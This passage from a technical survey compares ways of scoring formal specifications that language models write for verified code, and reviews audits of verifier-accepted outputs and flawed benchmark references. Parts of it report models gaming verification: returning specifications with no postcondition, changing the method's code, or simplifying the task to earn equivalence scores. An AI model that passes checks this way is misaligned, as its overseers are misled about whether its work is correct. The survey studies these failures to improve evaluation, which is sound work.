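Post-Harness did less well, matching the students' judgement of overall adequacy for 67 of the 100 specifications at the 0.75 threshold. How good that is depends on how many specifications the students considered adequate. If they had rejected two-thirds, a rule that rejected everything would have agreed with them about as often.

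Most of the disagreements came from preconditions that reject valid inputs, which Post-Harness measures only indirectly. Suppose the `changeCase` specification had an exact postcondition and a precondition that excluded only characters above "z". Of the five pairs, the precondition would reject only the one with "~", so PostCorr would be 1.0 and PostComp 0.8, and the specification would pass. A person could reasonably call it inadequate, since the method handles "~" correctly. Also requiring a high PreCorr would presumably remove some of these disagreements.

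### Mutation scores for whole programs

FormalBench's own measure alters the program instead of the output. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, take a specification that the original method satisfies, make many small changes to the method, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and run the verifier on each mutant. The Completeness Rate is

CR = mutants that fail verification / all mutants

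Most changes to a method make it compute something else, so many mutants (changed copies of the method) should fail verification against a demanding specification, and almost none should fail against one that requires nothing.

Misu and colleagues calculated this score for `changeCase` with 33 mutants. The model-written specification scored 0.36 (12 mutants), an empty one 0.09 (3 mutants) and an exact one 0.94 (31 mutants). The exact specification can't reach 1.0 because two mutants behave just like the original method.

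The score ranks the three specifications correctly but gives little help in improving them. Removing the faulty precondition, one of the two repairs needed, raises the score only from 0.36 to 0.39, a difference of one mutant. Even that gain is accidental, because OpenJML fails the extra mutant over a range check it can't prove in the altered code. The empty specification scores 0.09 for the same reason. If a revision makes the postcondition wrong, the original method no longer verifies and the score is undefined, so it can't show how far off the revision was.

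The Completeness Rate counts every outcome other than a successful verification, so timeouts raise it too. Of the 100 specifications that the students rated, 55 had a Completeness Rate. Only 27% of the failures counted for those 55 came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant, while 32% were timeouts and 40% were other verification failures.

Even so, the Completeness Rate ranks specifications well. On those 55, its correlation with the students' completeness ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for PostComp. Le-Cong and colleagues had also tested it against human judgement on 20 specifications and reported a kappa of 0.72. The average score was 0.91 for specifications that people called complete and 0.77 for the rest. The Completeness Rate may do better because each run covers every allowed input, whereas PostComp uses five. It may therefore be the better choice for comparing finished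 specifications, despite its noise.

An average Completeness Rate can mislead, though, because it leaves out every specification that fails to verify. In the FormalBench study, CodeLlama-34B had a Completeness Rate of 100% but a success rate of 0.1%, or about one of the 700 programs.

### Running the postcondition on good and bad outputs

Spec-Harness builds on measures that Endres and colleagues used in 2024. They called a postcondition correct if it held for the reference code on every test, and measured its completeness by how well it detected a language model's faulty versions of that code. They evaluated postconditions by running them, which doesn't work for every specification. For example, a specification in a verification language can make a statement about all integers, and no program can check every integer.

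Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, evaluated specifications by proof instead of execution. The method fixed the input and output in a Dafny stub and had the verifier check the postcondition. Completeness was the share of altered outputs that failed this check. Lahiri also worked on the measures of Endres and colleagues and on Spec-Harness. Chen and colleagues used much the same measurements as Lahiri (2024) to filter SAFE's training specifications.

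One of Lahiri's examples is a method that should return the elements two lists share. GPT-4 wrote a specification that required every returned element to occur in both lists and allowed no repeats. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer contains 4 and 5, but the specification also accepts 4 alone, 5 alone or an empty result, because it never requires the result to include every shared element. People had labelled the specification strong, but it got a completeness score of 0.6.

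Lahiri treated a failed proof as a rejection and argued that this was usually safe, because the verifier had just proved the same postcondition for the right output. Spec-Harness does not need this assumption because it requires a proof of the negation. But proof has difficulties that execution avoids. To confirm that 97 is prime, the solver may have to check every smaller number separately, and a recursive definition may need one unfolding for each element of a list. Lahiri's prototype could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in its dataset, although many of the failures were simple problems reading the files.

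*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with a Verus specification and a verified solution. Its tool, Post2Exe, again tests specifications by execution. It translates a postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. Running such a program takes little compute, so each problem can have far more tests than Spec-Harness uses. The medians are about 270 right outputs and 2,600 wrong ones per problem.

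The wrong outputs also come from more realistic mistakes. Xie and colleagues have a language model write five plausible but faulty solutions to each problem, and they keep those that pass some but not all of the tests. A second tool makes small changes to the verified code. If these methods produce too few wrong outputs, they change the right output directly. A faulty solution can produce an answer far from the right one, such as 20 instead of 10, so this method would probably expose the "10 or 20" postcondition that PostComp misses.

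In one problem, a method must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted the pair −9, −8 because it did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions this way and sent them back for revision. Post2Exe could translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. People reviewed the rest, including those that make claims about an unbounded range of values.

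### Checking whether a postcondition refers to the specification

Other checks use no tests. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for systems that write a Dafny specification in one file and the implementation in another. The specification file defines named properties, such as `MaxCorrect`, which the method's postcondition in the implementation file is supposed to include. If a model defines `MaxCorrect` carefully but leaves it out of the postcondition, Dafny does not have to prove that the method satisfies it.

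The "ensures-binding gate" detects this. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the method's `ensures` clauses and S the set of predicates and functions defined in the specification file. The gate accepts the method if

n ≥ 1, and at least one Eᵢ contains a name from S

The check only reads the syntax, takes less than ten milliseconds for each component and never calls the solver.

The gate is also easy to satisfy without a meaningful specification. In one of the paper's examples, `MaxCorrect` requires only a non-negative result. A method with `MaxCorrect` as its postcondition can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass Dafny and the gate. Post2Exe would need only one wrong output to catch this specification.

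The gate can also reject a complete specification. The `Largest` program in the opening section has a complete postcondition, but the gate would reject it because its `ensures` lines state the postcondition directly instead of using a named predicate. Vempaty and colleagues state that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. The gate's rejection rate therefore measures whether a system follows a convention. The gate is a useful quick filter for systems that adopt the convention, but its rejection rate is hard to interpret for others.

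### Rebuilding the specification from the description

None of these checks uses the task description. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) compares a verified program's code, specification and ordinary-language description with one another. Dafny first checks that the code meets the specification. GPT-4 then rebuilds parts from other parts, and each rebuild is judged by comparing it with the original.

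| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 rebuilds | How Clover compares it with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Code | Outputs on five inputs |
| Description | Code | Outputs on five inputs |
| Description | Specification | A proof in Dafny that the two are equivalent |
| Specification | Description | GPT-4's judgement |
| Code | Description | GPT-4's judgement |

A program passes only if all six checks succeed. Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 small textbook programs and four faulty variants of each, all of which Dafny accepts. With one run of each check, Clover accepted 45 of the correct programs. With ten runs, of which only one had to succeed, it accepted 52 (87%). It accepted none of the 240 faulty variants in either case.

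Some checks contributed much more than others. In 60 of the variants, the researchers had weakened only the specification. Rebuilding the code from the specification rejected only 26 of these with one run and 16 with ten, even though a vague specification allows many different programs. GPT-4 presumably guessed the obvious program from what remained of the specification. Rebuilding the specification from the description rejected all 60, even with ten runs, because Dafny then had to prove the two specifications equivalent. Comparing descriptions was less effective, since GPT-4 often overlooked missing information when the descriptions didn't contradict each other.

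Clover's record of zero false acceptances is encouraging, but it covers simple programs with faults that people introduced on purpose. Clover also needs a description precise enough to determine one output for every input. A model that misreads the description while writing the program may misread it again during the check. In one of Lahiri's examples, the task was to remove every element that occurs more than once, but GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each. Test cases exposed the mistake, but GPT-4 might have repeated it in a rebuild.

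### Two-way proofs

Ordinary verification shows that every result of the code satisfies the specification. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, add the reverse requirement, that every result the specification allows is the one the code returns. If f(i) is the code's output on input i, this means

P(i) and Q(i, y) ⇒ y = f(i)

for every input i and every possible result y. Code and specification that meet both requirements earn what the paper calls an equivalence score.

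Suppose a method returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition only requires the result to be at least a. To test the postcondition, a script introduces an arbitrary number, assumes that it satisfies the postcondition, calls the method and asserts that the number equals the method's result. For the inputs 1 and 2, the method returns 2, but 5 also satisfies the postcondition, so the proof fails. The full specification of `Largest` doesn't have this gap, because only the largest element satisfies it.

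This approach needs no tests or reference specification, and it covers all allowed inputs. But it gives no partial credit, and it rejects specifications that deliberately allow several answers. In the shared-elements task, for example, (4, 5) and (5, 4) are both right, so a good specification should accept either order. Lahiri considered a similar requirement for individual tests and decided against it for these reasons.

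A failure can also mean that Dafny couldn't find a proof. Sun and colleagues wrote their 60 textbook examples so that each specification determines a unique output, but Zeng and colleagues report that only 61% of that benchmark earns the equivalence score. Zeng and colleagues treat this as evidence of poor specifications, but some of the failures may come from the check. In another benchmark, one method swaps the first and last elements of an array. Zeng and colleagues fault its specification for not stating that the array's length stays the same, but a Dafny array can't change its length, so the extra clause wouldn't strengthen the specification.

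Where a trusted specification already exists, one can compare the two specifications directly and leave the code out. Xie and colleagues do this for preconditions. If P is the reference precondition and P̂ the generated one, a language model writes proofs of

P(i) ⇒ P̂(i) and P̂(i) ⇒ P(i)

for every input i, and Verus checks them. The implication from P to P̂ fails if the generated precondition excludes an input that the reference allows. The implication from P̂ to P fails if it admits an input that the reference excludes. The second requirement can be needlessly strict. If the problem statement limits a list to 100,000 elements and the model omits that limit, its precondition fails even if the method would work on longer lists. PreComp avoids this by counting only inputs on which the reference implementation actually fails.

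Postconditions are harder to compare in this way. Xie and colleagues found current models unreliable at proving them equivalent, so they use Post2Exe. A strict comparison also gives the same result for a nearly complete postcondition as for the postcondition `true`, since neither is equivalent to the reference.

### What stands in for the intent

All of these measures compare a specification with something already written. Spec-Harness and the Completeness Rate rely on reference code, and the equivalence score relies on the code that comes with the specification. Post2Exe uses outputs from verified solutions, which have the advantage of having also passed the hidden tests of the websites that published the problems. Clover relies on a description and a language model's reading of it.

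These measures compare a specification with code or tests, which can differ from the intent, as `changeCase` shows. The method swaps the case of a letter, but its code treats only the 26 unaccented letters as letters and returns "é" unchanged. Spec-Harness would record é → é as a valid pair. Even if the user wanted "É", a specification that required it would get a lower PostCorr score than one that copied the code's behaviour, which would get a full score. Errors in the tests have the same effect. Lahiri found that sound specifications failed because a test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

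The equivalence score is especially easy to inflate because a model can write both the code and the specification being compared. On a set of new problems that Zeng and colleagues created, GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent code and specifications, 2.65%, but many of its solutions achieved equivalence by simplifying the task. The paper therefore adds a second step, in which a language model translates the specification back into plain language and the user confirms that it describes what they wanted. In the experiments, Claude-4 took the user's place.

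## Audits of outputs that a verifier accepted

Hardware engineers encountered empty passes long before language models wrote code. They use model checkers, programs that test whether every possible run of a design satisfies a given property. For example, the property "every request is eventually granted" passes if a design mistake prevents any request from occurring, because there are none to grant. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who reported that typically 20% of properties passed in this way during the first verification runs of a new design.

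Beer and colleagues added that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the assumptions about the design's environment. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites other studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. Audits of language models' outputs raise the same questions of how often a pass is vacuous and whether a vacuous pass means that something is wrong.

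### Accepted specifications for Java methods

Misu and colleagues audited 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had accepted. These were for existing Java methods, 120 from SpecGenBench and 662 from FormalBench. Two older tools, Houdini and Daikon, generated a small part of the specifications. Six language models generated the rest, using prompts and repair procedures from the earlier projects SpecGen, AutoSpec and FormalBench. The researchers renamed every class and method beforehand so that a name like `BinarySearch` could not reveal the task.

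Of the accepted specifications, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition. In 1,888 of these cases, the model had returned the method without any annotations, so OpenJML had none to check. In 840 cases (5.6%), the model had changed the code, usually the body of the method. Some outputs had both faults, and 3,839 (25.7%) had at least one.

AutoSpec's zero-shot prompt, run with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had a pass rate of 38.5% on FormalBench, but all 255 of its accepted outputs were methods with no annotations. That pass rate is slightly higher than the 37.6% that Misu and colleagues report for the best prompt on that benchmark.

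Many specifications that did have a postcondition were weak. PostCorr is the share of right outputs that a specification accepts, and PostComp is the share of altered outputs that it rejects. Only 35.6% of all verifier-accepted specifications reached 0.75 on both. Specifications without a postcondition or with changed code score zero by rule. Leaving them out raises the figure to about 48%, so roughly half of the remaining specifications still scored below 0.75 on at least one measure. Of all verifier-accepted specifications, 18.9% accepted every right output but rejected less than a quarter of the altered ones.

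The true share of adequate specifications could be several points higher or lower than 35.6%. OpenJML had already proved that each method meets its specification, so the method's own outputs should satisfy the postcondition and PostCorr should be 1.0. Yet 34.8% of the accepted specifications had a PostCorr below 0.75. Zeros given by rule account for 25.7 points of that, and the other nine points probably reflect the scoring tool's limitations. If all the specifications in those nine points were adequate, the 35.6% would rise to about 45%. But 35.6% could also be too high, because the two postcondition scores can miss a precondition that excludes valid inputs.

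### How Houdini got the highest pass rate

Houdini's pass rate is far above that of any language model in the comparison, at 94.2% on SpecGenBench and 66.9% on FormalBench. (The April version of the study gave 86.7% on SpecGenBench.)

Houdini starts with many candidate clauses and deletes those that the verifier refutes, which weeds out false postconditions but not bad preconditions. When a verifier checks a method, it assumes the precondition, so nothing inside the method can refute it. Only code that calls the method has to prove that the precondition holds, and the benchmark tasks presumably contain little or no such code. For a method that takes an integer `x`, Houdini could therefore keep all of these clauses:

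```
//@ requires x < 0;
//@ requires x == 0;
//@ requires x > 0;
//@ ensures \result == 0;
//@ ensures \result != 0;
```

No value of `x` satisfies all three preconditions, so every postcondition holds trivially, including two that contradict each other. The verifier therefore does not delete either of them.

Misu and colleagues found that 93 of Houdini's 556 accepted specifications had no postcondition. In 90.7% of the other 463, the precondition rejected every valid test input. Only 2% of the SpecGenBench tasks and almost none of the FormalBench tasks received a specification that scored at least 0.75 on both postcondition measures.

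Houdini could still have seemed good on one score alone. A precondition that rejects everything also rejects every input on which the method fails, so on SpecGenBench, 49% of the tasks that have such inputs reached 0.75 on PreComp, the score for excluding them. But only 8% of the tasks reached 0.75 on PreCorr, the share of valid inputs that the precondition admits.

Cok describes a reachability check in OpenJML that should flag contradictory preconditions. The OpenJML command that Misu and colleagues print does not explicitly request this check, so either it was off or its warnings did not count as errors. Turning it on would be an easy way to catch the worst of these cases.

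Daikon, the other older tool, runs the method and generalises from what it observes. For a method that computes the absolute value of a number, a typical postcondition was that if the input was one of three observed values, the result was one of the three observed outputs, which is true but nearly useless. Of Daikon's 34 accepted specifications on SpecGenBench, only two reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores.

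### How the ranking changes

The table compares the five approaches on SpecGenBench. For the approaches that use language models, the pass rate is averaged over all prompts and models. A specification counts as adequate if it reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Approach | Pass rate | Accepted specifications that are adequate | Attempts that gave an adequate specification |
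|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini | 94.2% | 2% | 2% |
| SpecGen | 54.9% | 44.0% | 24% |
| AutoSpec | 51.9% | 41.1% | 21% |
| FormalBench prompts | 39.9% | 64.4% | 26% |
| Daikon | 28.3% | 5.9% | 2% |

Houdini has the highest pass rate, but the smallest share of its accepted specifications are adequate. The FormalBench prompts have the lowest average pass rate of the three language-model approaches, but their accepted specifications are the most likely to be adequate. One reason is that only 2.6% of their accepted specifications leave out the postcondition, compared with about a third for SpecGen and AutoSpec.

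Misu and colleagues conclude that the FormalBench prompts produce the most adequate specifications, which is true among the specifications that OpenJML accepted. But for someone who runs each approach once, the three approaches are about equally likely to produce an adequate specification. They differ by at most five points in the last column, within the study's margin of about six. On the FormalBench tasks, the same calculation gives 7% or 8% for all three.

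Most of the six models are now old, but the gap persists with newer ones. In one of the study's later runs, OpenAI's coding agent Codex used GPT-6.1 Sol and received feedback only from OpenJML. OpenJML accepted its specifications for 88% of the SpecGenBench tasks, but they were adequate for only 60% of the tasks. On 120 tasks from FormalBench, the figures were 74% and 25%.

### Programs that do not refer to a separate specification

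Vempaty and colleagues audited programs that a model wrote from a description. They reproduced the 2025 prototype that solves Python tasks through Dafny, this time with Claude Opus 4.7, and drew ten samples for each task in three benchmarks. They then applied their ensures-binding gate, which requires at least one postcondition to refer to a predicate or function defined in a separate specification file.

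| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Samples that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted samples that passed the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 samples, of which about 31 passed the gate. About 55 others had a postcondition that did not refer to a separate specification. Some of these postconditions may be good, like the one for `Largest`.

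The other 1,539 samples had no postcondition. Dafny proved properties such as loop termination for these samples, but it did not check whether the programs return the right answer.

Programs without a formal specification can still be correct. Most working software has none, and 94.2% of these 1,539 samples passed HumanEval's original tests. HumanEval+, a stricter test suite for the same problems, better indicates how many accepted programs were faulty. Of the 1,625 accepted samples, 1,270 passed it, so about 22% failed at least one test. The 1.9% is therefore a poor measure of how often the programs were wrong, but together with the 5.3% it shows how rarely Dafny's verdict concerned the task.

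The prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example contains a method with no postcondition, and the model mostly wrote programs without one too. The example also has a main program full of `expect` statements, each of which gives an input and the expected result. Dafny checks these statements only when the program runs, and assumes they are true during verification.

Vempaty and colleagues see the low figure as a flaw in the pass rate as a measure, not in the pipeline, which worked as intended. The pattern across benchmarks is consistent with an effect of the prompt. The share of samples with a postcondition doubled from HumanEval to LiveCodeBench, but the share that passed the gate hardly changed. However, the researchers did not run the pipeline with a different example, so they could not separate the prompt's effect from that of the model's ability or other features of the pipeline.

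### Verified programs that fail tests

Vempaty and colleagues made the gate compulsory in their own system, VCG. One agent splits a task into components, and other agents write Dafny specifications and implementations for them. A repair loop runs until both Dafny and the gate accept a component or the loop stops without success. Dafny then translates the result into Rust. A sample counts as fully verified only if every component passed both checks.

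| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified but failed held-out tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

A weak specification is the obvious suspect when a fully verified program fails a test, because the gate does not check how much a predicate requires. But a failure can have other causes too:

- The components may each meet their own specifications and still not add up to a solution of the whole task.
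- Dafny's translation into Rust may contain an error.
- The code that passes test inputs to the program and reads its outputs may convert a value wrongly.
- The test may be wrong, or may accept only one of several right answers.
- The program may run out of time or memory. In the AxDafny experiment, this accounted for every verified program that failed the original tests.

Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the 353 failures by cause. Their figures therefore give the rate at which fully verified programs failed, but only an upper limit on how many failed because of a bad specification.

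Passing the tests doesn't show that the specification was good, either. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 fully verified samples, about 85% of the total, passed the held-out tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the specifications of those 1,316 against the benchmark's reference specifications, using Post2Exe for the postconditions, and only 535 (40.7%) matched. That means about 35% of all the fully verified samples both passed the tests and had a specification that matched the reference.

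The 35% figure is probably too low, because the precondition check can be needlessly strict. Some failures may also come from converting VCG's Dafny specifications for Post2Exe, which was built for Verus. Even so, the difference between 85% and 35% is large enough to suggest that many programs in this audit were correct even though their proofs did not establish it.

### Results on VeriContest

The creators of VeriContest scored ten models by the same strict standard. In the benchmark's end-to-end task, a model receives only the description and has one attempt to write the specification, code and proof. The result counts if Verus accepts the proof, the specification matches the reference, and the code passes all the tests within the time limit. Xie and colleagues report these results for the four best models:

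| Model | Specification only | Code only | Proof only | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 97.5% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.6% | 94.1% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.2% | 95.4% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 93.8% | 13.5% | 3.5% |

The other six models scored below 1.5% end to end. For the proof-only task, the model received the reference specification and code. If GPT-5.5's successes on the three separate tasks were independent, it would succeed at all three about 7.7% of the time, close to its actual end-to-end score.

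VCG's end-to-end rate on the LeetCode problems was 7.79%. Vempaty and colleagues compare this with an earlier figure of 5.51% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 scores about 7% on the LeetCode problems in the current version of the benchmark. VCG could also repair its work, while GPT-5.5 had a single attempt, so the comparison does not show that VCG's design is better.

One benchmark problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search, but the only postcondition it proved was that the result has length two. A program that always returned two zeros would also have satisfied this postcondition. Verus accepted Claude's program, and it passed every test. Only the comparison with the reference exposed the weak specification, which a pass rate alone would have rewarded.

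GPT-5.5 wrote a far better specification for the same problem. It required a sorted list and tied the returned positions to the number being sought. But the proof did not connect the sorted order to the loop invariant well enough, so Verus rejected the program. Judged by pass rate alone, Claude's answer would count as a success and GPT-5.5's as a failure.

The published results don't include how many accepted programs failed the specification check, but they are enough to set a rough upper limit for Claude Opus 4.7, which had 36 complete successes and 970 failures. About 81% of the failures were syntax errors or failed verification, so at most 188 attempts passed Verus and then failed on the specification or the tests. If the true number is near that limit, Claude's accepted programs failed these later checks much more often than they passed them.

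These results date from a time when proofs were the main obstacle. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the benchmark's specifications and code, translated into Lean. It proved all 1,325 theorems for all 1,007 problems in the version they used, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The model could revise its proofs after feedback, so its success rate is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.8%, which came from single attempts. In a separate run with Verus, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

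Serbanuta and colleagues did not ask the model to write specifications for these problems, and their result does not update the other columns of the table. It does change what a pass rate can show. If a model can prove almost any true statement about its code, its pass rate will be close to 100% whether it specifies only that the output has length two or that the output is correct. The quality of the specification then has to be measured some other way.

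### A smaller gap in SkillForge

The SkillForge experiments also started from plain-language descriptions, but the gap between programs the verifier accepted and programs that matched the reference was much smaller. Liu and colleagues verified 91.6% of the 178 tasks with SkillForge and also proved 86.5% equivalent to the reference.

The researchers ran ten other methods with the same model, GPT-5.5, on the same tasks. The methods' pass rates ranged from 62.4% to 85.4%, and their equivalence rates were 5.7 to 8.4 points lower. Ranking the methods by equivalence rate instead of pass rate leaves the order unchanged. In the Java audit, by contrast, the choice of measure moved Houdini from first place to last. Pass rates can evidently compare methods fairly if the methods all produce about the same share of bad passes.

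In task counts, the gap is between 9 and 15 for all eleven methods, and exactly 12 for five of them. It hardly depends on how many tasks a method verifies. The same few tasks may cause the gap each time, perhaps because their descriptions are ambiguous or because Dafny cannot prove the equivalence even when it holds. This is a guess, since Liu and colleagues do not list the tasks, and the paper has the weaknesses described earlier.

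The simplest explanation for the small gap is that the tasks are easier. A third of them are single-clause predicates or functions without loops, which give a model fewer chances to leave out part of the requirement. SkillForge's instructions also forbid the model from changing the specification while it writes the code, but this probably isn't the main reason, since the methods without this rule had only slightly larger gaps.

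### Counting bad passes and explaining them

An audit can establish how often bad passes occur for the models, prompts and tasks that it covers. Explaining them is harder, as a further result from Vempaty and colleagues shows. In the reproduced Python pipeline, programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than programs without one:

| | With a postcondition | Without a postcondition |
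|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 59.6% | 66.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 53.2% | 62.6% |

This could mean that writing specifications makes a model's code worse, for example because the model simplifies its program to make the proof easier. But the model chose when to write a postcondition, and it may have done so more often on hard problems, where its code would have failed more often anyway. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same model on the same tasks with the same budget, and require a postcondition in only one of two groups of runs.

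The missing postconditions in the Java audit also have several possible explanations. All three language-model approaches used the same six models, so the difference between 2.6% and a third must come from the prompts and the surrounding procedures. But a model may never have written the postcondition, or it may have written one and deleted it after OpenJML reported an error. Only the second would mean that verifier feedback made the specification worse. The final outputs look the same either way, so an audit would have to compare them with the drafts from each round of repair to tell which happened.

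## Audits of the specifications in benchmarks

The weak postcondition in Claude's binary search was found only because VeriContest has a reference specification to compare it with. But references can be wrong too, and their errors affect every pass rate that depends on them. A reference that requires too little can let a faulty program pass, and one that no program can satisfy makes even a correct program fail.

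Suppose that a share w of a benchmark's tasks have specifications so weak that every model passes, a share u have specifications that no program can satisfy, and a model solves a share t of the rest. Its pass rate is

w + t(1 − w − u)

If w = u = 0.1, a model that solves half of the sound tasks scores 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. But a model that solves none of the sound tasks scores 10%, and one that solves all of them scores 90%. The best models' remaining failures may therefore come mostly from errors in the benchmark.

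### The audit of CLEVER

CLEVER, a Lean benchmark from 2025, has 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval. Each task has a plain-language description and a human-written reference specification. The model must write its own specification from the description, prove it equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed all four steps on more than one task.

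In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on the whole benchmark: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with the open model Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not finish a task could blame an error in the reference, or report that the reference and its own specification were both defensible readings of the description. It had to support either verdict with an argument or a counterexample.

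The researchers merged the verdicts from Claude's runs and inspected them by hand. They counted 80 tasks with an arguably wrong reference, 4 that were infeasible because of parts the model could not change, and 13 whose description allowed a reading different from the reference. Two tasks fall into two of these groups, so 95 of the 161 tasks had at least one problem. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

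The other two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, provide a check on Claude's verdicts. At least one of them marked the reference as flawed on 77 of the 81 tasks where Claude had found a flaw in the reference or in a helper function it relies on. GPT-5.4 also marked as flawed eight references that were judged sound in the audit, but five of those are for tasks that can be read in more than one way. An earlier project that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18 tasks.

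Two of the infeasible tasks require proofs of mathematical conjectures that were open when Sosso and colleagues wrote. A third has a faulty helper function. The fourth requires a rational root of a polynomial, but some polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have none. The reference accepts an approximate root, but the description doesn't mention approximation, so a model that follows the description literally writes a specification that no program can meet.

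### The errors in the references

Of the 80 flawed references, 48 express a requirement incorrectly in Lean and 34 misstate the task itself; two do both. The table groups the audit's twelve error types. Its counts add up to 85 because five references have errors of two types.

| Error | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "implies" | 15 | Task 49, explained below |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | A program that always returns −1 passes |
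| A requirement that extends to invalid inputs | 7 | No program can satisfy the specification if the input text has the wrong format |
| Other Lean pitfalls | 16 | Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so a negative answer becomes 0 |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The specification for an encryption function describes decryption |
| Missing requirement or special case | 12 | Zeros pass as positive even numbers |
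| Excessive requirement | 2 | The tolerance is too tight for an answer rounded to two decimals |

Task 49 asks for the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by p, which only makes sense if p is positive. In simplified form, the reference and the version its author presumably intended are:

reference: p > 0 and result = 2ⁿ mod p

intended: p > 0 implies result = 2ⁿ mod p

The reference specification and the intended version agree for positive p. At p = 0, the intended version is true, but the reference is false whatever the program returns. The specification has to hold for every input, and 0 is a natural number in Lean, so no program can satisfy the reference. In Dafny, `p > 0` would be a `requires` clause, and this mistake would be very unlikely. CLEVER puts the whole specification into one Lean formula, so the specification's author has to write the implication by hand.

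Some verdicts are less clear-cut. Task 27 asks for a function that swaps the case of every letter, much like `changeCase`. The reference requires only that each output letter have the opposite case from the input letter, so "Hello" could become "aBCDE". The audit lists this among the 80 errors, although elsewhere the paper calls it an uncommon but defensible reading.

Claude proved its programs correct against 104 of the 161 references, but 34 of those 104 were flawed, so about a third of its accepted programs met a specification that did not properly describe the task. Among the tasks with flawed references, Claude succeeded most often where the error had made the reference weaker, passing 13 of those 17 tasks compared with 21 of the other 64.

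### How scoring by proved equivalence fails

Two-way proofs compare a specification with code, but CLEVER compares a specification with another specification. If P is the reference and Q the model's version, the model must prove that for every program f,

(P holds for f on every input) if and only if (Q holds for f on every input)

This strict test rejected many good specifications. In the first run, it accepted 59 of Claude's 161. The agent concluded that for 88 of the other 102, the reference was wrong or both versions were defensible. Only 14 failed because of errors in Claude's specification or because time ran out.

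Task 30, for example, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The reference specification allows them in any order, so for the list 5, −1, 3 it accepts both 5, 3 and 3, 5. Claude's specification requires the original order and accepts only 5, 3. A user might well prefer Claude's version, but the test rejects it.

Sosso and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving the agents writing guidelines and test cases. The number of Claude's specifications that counted as valid readings rose from 147 to 157, but the number proved equivalent fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude for up to four readings of each of the 105 tasks that still lacked an equivalence proof. Claude wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them, across 11 tasks, matched the reference.

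The test can also accept a bad specification. Suppose a model's specification for task 49 is "p > 0 and result = 0". This is wrong, but both it and the reference are false at p = 0, so no program satisfies either one on every input. Both sides of the "if and only if" are therefore false for every program, and the equivalence holds. A model that wrote the intended specification would fail the test, because a correct program satisfies that specification but not the reference.

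Claude proved two equivalences of this empty kind, on tasks 67 and 160. Sosso and colleagues propose comparing the specifications separately on each input. In the example, with n = 3 and p = 5, the correct remainder is 3, which satisfies the reference but not "result = 0", so the two specifications would no longer count as equivalent. Another remedy is to require, for each specification, a program that provably satisfies it.

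### What CLEVER's scores measure

How well Claude did depends heavily on which tasks and which specifications count.

| What counts as a success | Tasks counted | Claude's successes |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent specification and a program proved against the reference | All 161 | 59 (36.6%) |
| The same | 78 feasible tasks with a sound reference | 59 (75.6%) |
| A program proved against Claude's own specification, if that is a valid reading | 157 without a defect in the fixed parts | 151 (96.2%) |

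The first row uses CLEVER's own criterion. The original evaluation scored 1 of 161 by the same criterion, but it used earlier models and different tools, and it allowed ten minutes per attempt, while Claude had an hour. The count of 59 also includes tasks for which Claude could submit several specifications.

Removing the faulty tasks doubles the score without any change in what Claude did. The further rise to 96.2% partly reflects a more lenient standard. Claude could succeed with either of two specifications, and the agents themselves judged whether these were valid, although the researchers inspected the judgements. The CLEVER team confirmed the verdicts on its own reference specifications but not those on Claude's. A fair score for these tasks is probably between 76% and 96%.

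### The vericoding benchmark

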